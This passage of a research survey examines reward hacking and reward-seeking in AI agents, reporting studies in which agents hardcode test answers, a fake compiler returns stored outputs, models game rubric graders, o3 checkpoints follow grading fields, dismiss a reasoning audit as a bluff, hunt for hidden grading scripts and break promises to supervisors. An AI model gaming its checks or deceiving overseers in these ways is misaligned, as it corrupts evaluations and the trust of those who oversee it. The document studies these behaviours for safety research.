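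Seeing the earlier tests raised the success rate by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean runs in both conditions. The gain was about the same whether human developers or the agent itself had written the existing code. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the gain to agents using the tests to notice when a change broke an earlier feature and to learn names and conventions that the next hidden tests would depend on. An agent could not have copied the new answers from the tests it saw, so the gain seems to come from useful information rather than cheating. However, the researchers measured only success, not attempts to game the visible tests.

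*FeatureArc* (2026) illustrates why agents need to know the names and conventions that tests expect. It tests agents on software that grows in stages, and hides the tests that decide whether they pass. Of 1,304 failed stages, 228 failed because the hidden tests would not compile against the agent's code. Mismatched interfaces, such as a missing function name or the wrong type of input, caused 61.4% of these, or about 140. Visible tests would have exposed such errors immediately, although about three quarters of the missing names also appeared in the current or an earlier specification. Passing the agents' own tests barely predicted success on the hidden ones.

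More visible tests do not always help. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 large programs, including databases and compilers. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while held-out tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers measured the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

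between the two pass rates. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. On a compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. The extra tests seem to have helped where the agent could already build the features but did not know it had to connect them.

### What a failed held-out test proves

Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between a model's scores on visible and held-out tests. They call it the reward hacking gap, but a model can also produce a gap by making mistakes without cheating. Every model they tested passed nearly all the visible tests, while weaker models did worse on the held-out ones. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a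 fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme example, which was plainly gaming, one agent's "compiler" recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program that managed the attempts selected the fake compiler because its visible score was higher. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and much of the gap between visible and held-out scores came from features that worked separately but failed when combined.

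*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested how well held-out tests detect gaming in smaller programming problems. Agents could read and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held out up to 30%. Some honest programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Some incomplete solutions passed everything because the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. A few agents stored answers for only some of the tests and failed even the visible suite, so checking only agents that passed the visible tests would have missed them.

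A language model that read the submitted code detected cheating better, and adding held-out tests helped little. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and missed no confirmed case of cheating. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases among 308 submissions, too few to rank the best judges reliably. Model judges also do worse on larger projects. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheats on single-function problems but only 42% to 65% on bug fixes in real software.

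### The same access, different behaviour

The agents in Gabor and colleagues' experiment had the same access to all 154 problems, but they cheated at a far higher rate on the nine whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded test answers in 1 of the 145 sound problems and 4 of the 9 faulty ones. Claude Code did so in 3 of each, and Gemini CLI in none of the sound problems and 2 of the faulty ones. Nine problems is a small sample, but the pattern matches the earlier finding that agents cheat often on impossible tasks. Agents seem most likely to exploit visible tests when honest work does not pass them.

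A model's past training also affects whether it cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model received a solution file and a test file and could change either. It earned reward if the tests passed, while the researchers separately checked its answer against the original puzzle. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the puzzle, despite having the same access to the tests.

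The researchers then gave the models some preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. After this, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the examples that contained cheating and repeated that model's training, cheating stayed near zero and about 78% of its answers were correct. They did not try hiding the tests, so the experiment cannot compare that remedy with removing the examples. It does show that write access to the tests is not enough to make a model cheat.

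### Gaming criteria the model never sees

Open-ended questions have no tests to run, so developers often grade answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model judges which criteria each answer meets. The model being trained receives only the question and, after it answers, a score. If hiding reward-relevant state were enough to prevent gaming, a model trained this way should not game the rubric.

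Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three more capable models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated how much of the newly earned credit was undeserved:

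$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t} J_{k,t}}{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the sums run over all questions and criteria. $N_{k,t}$ is 1 if the training grader credits criterion $k$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint. $J_{k,t}$ is 1 if all three reference models reject that criterion. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the reference models unanimously reject six of them, $E_t$ is 60%.

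| Subject | Weak grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Late in training, most of the credit the model gained from the weak grader was for criteria the model had not met. Typical errors included crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or that discussed the right topic without making the required point. The stronger grader made the same kinds of errors less often.

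As training progressed, the model also wrote more as if it had seen the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had it write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write the same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank during training. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking or began to grow partway through, about when the reference models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This suggests that the model first learned what good answers contain and then learned which errors the grader makes.

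A stronger grader cannot fix a rubric that leaves out important criteria. After medical training with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

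The experiment had no condition in which the model could see the rubric during training. It therefore shows that hiding the rubric does not prevent gaming, but not whether hiding it reduces or delays gaming.

### Changing the criteria at every step

A model can learn hidden criteria from its scores because the criteria stay the same. A habit that satisfies "well organised" earns credit on every question that has this criterion, at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made the reward less predictable by ignoring a random part of each rubric at each training step:

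$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

$s_k$ is 1 if the grader judges criterion $k$ to be met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 otherwise. Training compares several answers to the same question, so all of them are scored on the same reduced rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested models on new questions every 20 steps, using both the training grader and a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger grader's medical score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger grader's scores for this model size.

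| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peaks but reduced the later decline. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of each rubric was left. Smaller models benefited less consistently. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

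The method works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, and the habit still earns credit the other 75%. Dropping similar criteria together raises the chance of losing both to 50%, and it further improved the stronger grader's scores at every model size.

The model never sees the rubric, with or without dropout, so dropout helps by making the grader harder to learn rather than by hiding more of it. Dropout only slows the problem. Even with half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

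## Does an agent that can see how it is graded come to pursue the grade?

An agent that exploits a visible test may have learned only a trick for passing tests, or it may have become a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour whenever its beliefs about the grader change. Late versions of one OpenAI model did so in experiments published in 2026, even when they believed that users or developers wanted something else. But nobody appears to have tested whether showing an agent its reward or grading criteria during training makes it more likely to become a reward-seeker.

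### Altering the displayed reward

Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposes a direct test. Researchers would train an agent that observes the reward from its previous step and can remember a running total. At test time, they would change the displayed reward and measure whether the agent pursues it or the original reward.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each red block it sorts, and a display shows its latest reward. At test time, the display shows 1 for blue blocks and 0 for red ones. Under Hubinger's proposal, the possible outcomes would mean the following.

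| What the robot does | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Keeps sorting red blocks | Training stored the goal in the robot's parameters |
| Sorts neither colour well | The same, but the altered display disrupts the robot's behaviour |
| Switches to blue blocks | The robot works out its goal from the display |

Hubinger calls the first two outcomes internalization and the third modelling. Modelling could be good or bad for safety. An agent that looks to the world to find out what people want may be easy to correct. But an agent with some other goal could also learn what its training rewards and do it only to avoid being changed.

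Hubinger asks for comparisons with two agents. One would never see its reward, which would show how much the display matters. The other would see the reward for every available action before each choice. It could learn simply to pick the largest number, so it seems the most likely to follow an altered display. Hubinger also suggests adding noise to the display, or passing the reward through an untrained neural network so that the agent has to learn to decode it.

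Even if the agent clearly switched to following the altered display, the result would be hard to interpret. In the version of the two-door task with no sign, the prize stays behind one door for ten episodes and the agent sees its last reward. The agent can solve this task with a simple rule, keeping the same door after a reward of 1 and switching after −1. If the display is reversed, a correct first guess shows −1 and the agent switches to the wrong door, while a wrong first guess shows 1 and the agent stays there. Either way, it opens the wrong door in the other nine episodes, for an average true return of −9 and an average displayed return of +9. Hubinger's criteria would count this as modelling, yet the agent is only following the rule and using the display as a clue to the prize's location. A more revealing test would add a lever that changes only the display and that the agent had never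 met in training, because the rule gives the agent no reason to pull it.

A brief search found no published version of Hubinger's experiment. The closest results come from studies with different aims. When Atrey and colleagues altered the on-screen score in Amidar, the trained agent played worse, which resembles the second row of the table. In Kumar and colleagues' apple-collecting world, an agent trained on the reward read from the two blocks went straight to the blocks, moved them and ignored the apples. Training continued to reward that agent for moving the blocks, so the result does not show how an agent responds when its display changes after training. An agent that learned by copying a demonstrator in the same world did not tamper with the blocks.

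### Does reward become the goal?

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai pointed out that "RL agent" can mean either an agent trained by reinforcement learning or an agent that tries to maximize reward. Dai suggested that an agent of the first kind seems less likely to become the second kind if it never has direct access to its step rewards. Dai gave no evidence for this claim, offering it as an example of what clearer terms would let people say.

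Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argues that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its aim. The training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computation came before it. If a robot earns reward for taking out the rubbish, training strengthens that habit, and the robot needs no concept of reward for this to happen. Turner objects to comparing such agents with the people of Hanoi who farmed rats in 1902 to collect a government bounty on tails. Those people already wanted money, whereas a model does not start training wanting reward.

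Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this view. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, but the goal it learned was to run to the right, not to get the coin or the reward.

Critics reply that when completing the task does not earn the most reward, a capable agent could score higher with the policy "do what I expect to earn reward" than with "complete the task", so training should favour the first policy over time. This argument holds only if the agent tries such behaviour and its simpler habits earn less than the maximum reward. Otherwise, training has no higher-scoring behaviour to strengthen. Early in training, completing the task and earning reward usually coincide, so an agent could come to pursue either or both.

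Training an agent on a wide range of tasks might lead it to pursue reward rather than goals specific to one task. Asking how the grader will judge the result could help it take out rubbish, solve a chess problem or fix a broken program, while a habit of taking out rubbish helps only with the first.

### A model of how reward-seeking could emerge

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It divides a language model's attempts at tasks into those that include reasoning about reward and those that do not. For a single environment, the idea needs three quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt includes reward-seeking reasoning, $a$ the success rate of attempts with it, and $b$ the success rate of attempts without it, called the local skill. The average reward is then

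$$J = pa + (1-p)b$$

If training pushes the log-odds of each quantity in the direction that raises $J$, we get

$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{logit} p = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{logit} a = \alpha\,p\,a(1-a), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{logit} b = \beta\,(1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the learnabilities, which set how quickly each skill improves with use. Either kind of reasoning can eventually succeed every time, so the outcome depends on which gets ahead first.

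Suppose $p = 0.01$, $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.4$ and both learnabilities are 1. Reward-seeking grows at a rate of about 0.002 and the local skill at about 0.24, or 120 times as fast. The local skill overtakes reward-seeking while reward-seeking is still rare, and training then makes reward-seeking rarer.

A greater diversity of environments can reverse the outcome. Suppose there are 5,000 such environments, and an increase in reward-seeking in one carries over to each of the others at 20% of its strength, while local skills do not carry over at all. Reward-seeking now grows about 1,000 times faster than before, at a rate of about 2, and takes over before the local skills do. If the initial value of $p$ were halved, reward-seeking would need roughly twice as many environments to take over. This matches the finding in *Physics of RL* that the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight on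 log-log axes. If everything carried over equally well, adding environments would speed up all three quantities by the same factor and would not change which outcome occurs.

The post also simulates environments that vary in difficulty and in similarity to one another. Reward-seeking again became more common as diversity grew, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

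Reward-seeking helps only if the agent can infer what the reward is, and a footnote to the post makes this a condition of its argument. If the agent had no way to infer the reward, $a$ would be no higher than $b$, and reward-seeking would not grow. A visible test or rubric makes the inference easier and so should raise $a$. This gives Dai's suggestion a possible mechanism, although the post's model does not include visibility as a variable. Hiding the criteria may only delay the effect, since agents can learn hidden criteria from their scores.

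The post lists several of its own unrealistic simplifications. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, and adds up transfer effects linearly. It also assumes that practicing a task without thinking about reward never improves attempts that involve thinking about reward. Dropping that last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. One commenter would add a penalty for each skill a model maintains. If reasoning about the grader works only in combination with ordinary skill, a model may do better to use its capacity for ordinary skill alone. Another commenter points out that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so transfer alone cannot define reward-seeking. The post proposes measuring skill gaps and transfer in small language models before applying any of this to large training runs.

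### A prompt with a visible grading field

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests models with a prompt in which the user asks for one kind of number, such as an even one, but a field of grading data indicates that an odd one will earn the reward. It compares three versions of OpenAI's o3: an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model) from training focused on capabilities, and the version OpenAI released.

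The late checkpoint followed the grading field more often than the other two checkpoints did, across several wordings of the instructions. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed fields called "score" or "grade", but it did not follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", so it was doing more than copying any conspicuous number. The late checkpoint followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be hard to read, which the model decoded by reasoning alone.

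Stronger instructions reduced the behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the field even after the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the researchers did not want it. Warnings about audits had some effect, but in some cases the model still followed the hint when it was almost certain to be caught. In one variant, the prompt said that a human would read the model's reasoning whenever it broke the user's instructions, and in some runs the model decided that this was a bluff.

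A model may also look for grading information it wasn't given. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints searched for grading scripts or rubrics in roughly a quarter to a third of the runs where they could use a command line, the late one more often. One model found a hidden grading script that checked for a particular piece of text-processing code, then added that code to its answer even though it had nothing to do with the task.

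These experiments show that some models act on grading information when they see it, but they do not establish that seeing such information during training caused this behavior, because nobody trained a matching model without that information.

### Why train in a belief instead of stating it?

A capable model may notice that a prompt setting a grader against a user looks like a test. It may then favour the user because it thinks the real evaluator wants that, in which case reward-seeking would produce an answer that hides it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, met this problem when they stated conflicting preferences in prompts. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but which leaned further varied between tests. Across five other tests that also relied on information in the prompt or workspace, the early checkpoint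 scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth.

The researchers expected reward-seeking to increase with training, and when they didn't find this, they took it as a sign that the prompts were unreliable. This inference is partly circular, but they also have independent evidence for it, because the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and was worse at following instructions in general.

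They therefore trained the beliefs into the models. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the belief as true. One set might report that OpenAI's automated grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents described only what the grader or another party preferred and never how AI models behaved, so the trained model had no behaviour to imitate.

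In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in the reward models that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit those errors. The new study examines what a model does when it believes something about its grader but hasn't been trained to act on that belief.

A single belief is not enough to measure this. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts to write them, it may have concluded that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would respect the law, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. In the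 other copy they swap preferences. The gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If 90% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model influenced by neither party would have a gap near zero. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a feature that appears in 95% of programs can rise by only 5 percentage points, however strong the model's preference.

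The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered the choice of quotation marks and the handling of errors. None of these style choices makes a program more correct.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It was less reliable for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully removed that tendency.

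### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. The grader's advantage over each of the other parties, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to anyone its documents described. The grader's advantage grew clearly on short Python tasks, but the results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

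A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it could get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
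|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader rewarded in both cases. The pattern was similar in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify safety records. The model broke its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% rate does not show that they made it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model keeps its word, when its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

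All four checkpoints could almost always recall the grader's preference when asked, which is evidence against the idea that the late checkpoint scored higher because it had learned the documents better. For the style features, the late checkpoint also had the larger gap when the researchers compared responses of similar length. In their reasoning on four of the coding tasks, the checkpoints often mentioned the grader's preference and almost never anyone else's, so they may often have considered only the grader's preference rather than weighing the leadership's wishes and overruling them.

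Training a model to game tests also widened the gap in the grader's favour. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. The average gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that gamed tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. Both models could read and change their tests in training, and no version was trained with the tests hidden, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing the tests from the effect of earning reward by changing them.

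The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also relies on the model treating the planted beliefs as true. The researchers scanned about 80,000 responses and found one in which a model wondered whether such a belief was a trick, but they would have missed any doubts that a model did not write down. Another reason for caution is that, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), planting beliefs with synthetic documents did not protect models against the broader misalignment that learning to reward-hack can cause.

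### Safety-trained and newer models

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so their results do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. In the toy grading environment, the released o3 followed the grading field less often than the late checkpoint did. But released models can have this tendency too, since gpt-oss-120b already had its 33-point gap when OpenAI released it.

Højmark and colleagues tested the safety-trained GPT-5.5 only with prompts. It clearly favoured the grader when the preferences appeared in the developer's instructions. When they appeared in the user's message, whether the model looked like a reward-seeker depended on a single line hinting at a hidden test. The grader's advantage was 40 points over users and 19 over OpenAI's leadership without that line, but −5 and −9 with it.

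A brief search found no contrastive measurement of a newer frontier model. The available evidence concerns whether models notice grading, which they could do without pursuing the grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two of Anthropic's system cards. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward. When Anthropic suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the awareness had some influence on what it did.

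OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model considers in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. The card warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Written reasoning is also an incomplete measure of metagaming, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them.

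### A goal, a means or confusion?

A model might value reward for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals (instrumental reward-seeking). Or it might simply misunderstand what the user wants. The discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* covers all three possibilities without reaching agreement.

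Confusion could explain some individual responses, since the prompt contained two conflicting requests and the model's reasoning about it was long and tangled. It explains the late checkpoint's overall behaviour less well. If the model had been trying to do what the user wanted, it should not have followed the grading field when told plainly that the user did not want it to.

Those who think the model pursues this aim for its own sake point to how openly it misbehaved. A model with a secret long-term goal would have good reason to avoid such an obvious hack, because developers who noticed it might retrain the model and remove that goal. Redwood Research similarly expects "honest tests" to expose an idealized reward-seeker, because such a model will take a reward even when doing so reveals its motives. It expects these tests to be less able to detect other motives, such as wanting to be deployed.

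One of the researchers involved replied that this overestimates how much the model plans and how vigilant developers are. The checkpoint had received no training to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to avoid exposure. It often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the hack. Developers also release models that game tests, so a model might correctly expect no serious consequences. A model with a further goal could also have learned to pursue reward by habit, without thinking about that goal each time. The researcher doubts that this model could pursue a hidden long-term plan, but concludes that its motive remains unknown.

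Safety training also makes this question harder to answer. The released o3 followed the grading field less often, perhaps because training had made it less likely to pursue reward or because it had learned to recognise this kind of trap. The same researcher suspects that recognition played a large part, since the model's reasoning discussed alignment tests at length when it did not follow the hint. Nobody had yet checked whether that reasoning caused the refusals.

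These findings narrow Turner's position but do not refute it. When asked whether results on reward hacking show a model optimizing for reward, Turner answered "Kinda, but not in the way I'm talking about". The o3 checkpoints show that a model can come to reason about reward and act on it, but not that this must happen or that reward becomes the model's final aim.

Contrastive beliefs cannot identify that aim either, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, because both kinds of reward-seeker follow the grader while it has power over them. Once that power ends, an instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader, while a terminal one might keep looking for something to satisfy.

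## What happens when the information is removed?

An agent may use reward-relevant information throughout training and then have to work without it. For example, a robot may lose access to the simulator's exact coordinates, or a language model to the rubric in its prompt. The behaviour may persist because the agent also learned to produce it from other inputs, or collapse because the agent depended on the missing information. The agent may also stay competent but follow a cue that only happened to accompany the right answer.

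Suppose a lamp hangs above the correct door in the two-door task. Following the lamp earns 1 and reading the sign first earns 0.9, so reinforcement learning trains the agent to ignore the sign. When the lamp goes dark, this agent can only guess, and its average reward falls to 0. An agent that sometimes trained with the lamp off reads the sign and still earns 0.9. If a doormat always lay in front of the correct door during training, an agent may have learned to walk to the mat instead, and losing the lamp doesn't change its reward as long as the mat is still in front of the correct door.

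### The brake light

The brake-light example of collapse comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive by copying a human, using images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

1. The human sees a pedestrian and brakes. The light comes on and stays on until the human releases the brake.
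2. The light is therefore already on in almost every recorded frame of braking. If a stop lasts 30 frames, the rule "brake when the light is on" is right in 29 of them.
3. The network learns this rule, because it fits the recordings almost perfectly and a light is easier to recognise than a pedestrian.
4. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light comes on.

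A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on its view of the road, and it drives well. The first network drove worse because of the extra information. The dashboard light still works when that network is driving, but it no longer shows what a competent driver has just decided to do.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but lowered the game score.

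Their repair uses experiments, because recordings alone generally cannot show which inputs caused the expert's actions. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs:

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

$G$ is a list of ones and zeros, and each zero hides one input. With the 30 image features used for Pong, there are $2^{30}$ possible lists, about a billion. The method runs the policy with only a sample of these lists, records the total reward, and estimates how much each input helps. On the two control tasks, it found the true causes within tens of episodes and discarded the previous action. Hiding inputs at random during training, without this search, helped less.

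### Copying the last action

A policy can make the same mistake without a brake light if recent camera frames show what it has just done. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats its last action matches the expert at every moment except when the light turns green, but if it were driving, it would never start moving.

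They tested this on simulated robots by predicting each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than those of the experts they had copied, and for the humanoid the prediction error was about 38 times smaller. Their remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains those features to make that recovery fail. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the features can keep any information that the two actions share.

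*BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often worsens the performance of robots that learn by imitation, and that copying actions is only one of the shortcuts these robots find. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone to fly through simulated forests by copying an expert. The drone's commands differed from the expert's by a median of only 0.02 metres per second on held-out recordings, yet it completed none of its 60 missions.

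Lee found the cause by replacing one input at a time with its value from another moment. The table shows the median change in the drone's commanded velocity, in metres per second. For comparison, the expert's commands at two different moments typically differed by 1.13.

| Training | Last command replaced | Measured velocity replaced | Image replaced | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0% |
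| One round of DAgger | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 21.1% |
| Three rounds, last command withheld | – | 1.10 | – | 11.1% |
| Three rounds, last command and velocity withheld | – | – | 0.43 | 13.3% |
| Three rounds, both hidden in half of the training frames | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 15.6% |

When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity, which carries almost the same information. Withholding both inputs made the policy respond to the image but match the expert less closely, and some information about the last command still reached it through another network. Hiding both inputs half the time left the policy heavily dependent on the last command. Lee trained each policy only once, so the smaller differences in missions completed may be due to chance.

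### When the reward stops but training continues

Removing the reward itself has a different effect. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained an agent to reach a green square in a small grid. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, and each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045. After 6,000 episodes they removed the caregiver but continued training, and the agent soon stopped going to the square.

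The agent stopped travelling to squares because training continued after the caregiver left, when those trips lowered its reward. With the caregiver present, reaching a square four steps away earned $0.4 - 0.18 = 0.22$, ignoring discounting. Without the caregiver, the same trip earned −0.18, while turning on the spot earned 0. The policy had never observed the caregiver's reward, so the caregiver's departure did not remove an input. If training had ended at that point, the policy's parameters would have stayed the same, and so would its behaviour in the same grids.

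A second agent also trained a network to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and action. When the caregiver left, these predictions replaced the reward, and the agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. In another experiment, agents trained on grids with one obstacle, then moved to grids with five. An agent that kept learning from its predicted rewards adapted to the new grids without the caregiver and did better than a frozen policy.

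The predictions have to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predictor on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward rose while it reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops for which the predictor wrongly predicted high reward.

### Following a different cue

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the coin experiment mentioned earlier, using the game CoinRun. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually without collecting the coin. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, an agent learned to go to that corner.

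A formal condition separates this outcome from collapse. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward in the new setting and behaviour $\tau$ for which

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of the behaviour if the agent is pursuing some goal, and the right side is its probability under policies that pursue no goal. A drone that drifts into a tree would probably not meet the condition, but an agent that crosses a difficult level to reach the wrong place would.

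In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent followed colour over shape, and position could not have been the cue here.

None of these experiments removed reward-relevant information. The coin was still visible, and the researchers changed only whether it appeared in its usual position. The results show that an agent can see the relevant object throughout training and still learn to follow something else, but the experiments didn't test what happens when an agent that relies on the coin can no longer see it.

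The CoinRun results suggest how a removal test could mislead. If someone hid the coin but left it at the end of the level, the agent would probably score about as well as before, and an observer might conclude that it had learned to find the coin by other means. Moving the coin reveals that the agent was relying on the coin's usual location. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent miss it much less often in the test levels.

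### Taking away permission to game

Developers sometimes want a behaviour to disappear along with the information. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with a prompt that requests or permits an unwanted behaviour, then remove that prompt before deployment. Suppose flawed tests reward a model for hardcoding their answers. With an ordinary prompt, training teaches the model to hardcode whenever it gets a coding task. If the prompt permits hardcoding, the model may do it from the start, so training has less to change and may teach the model to hardcode only when given that prompt.

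*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that when a model was trained on insecure code, only prompts that mentioned the behaviour prevented broader misalignment.

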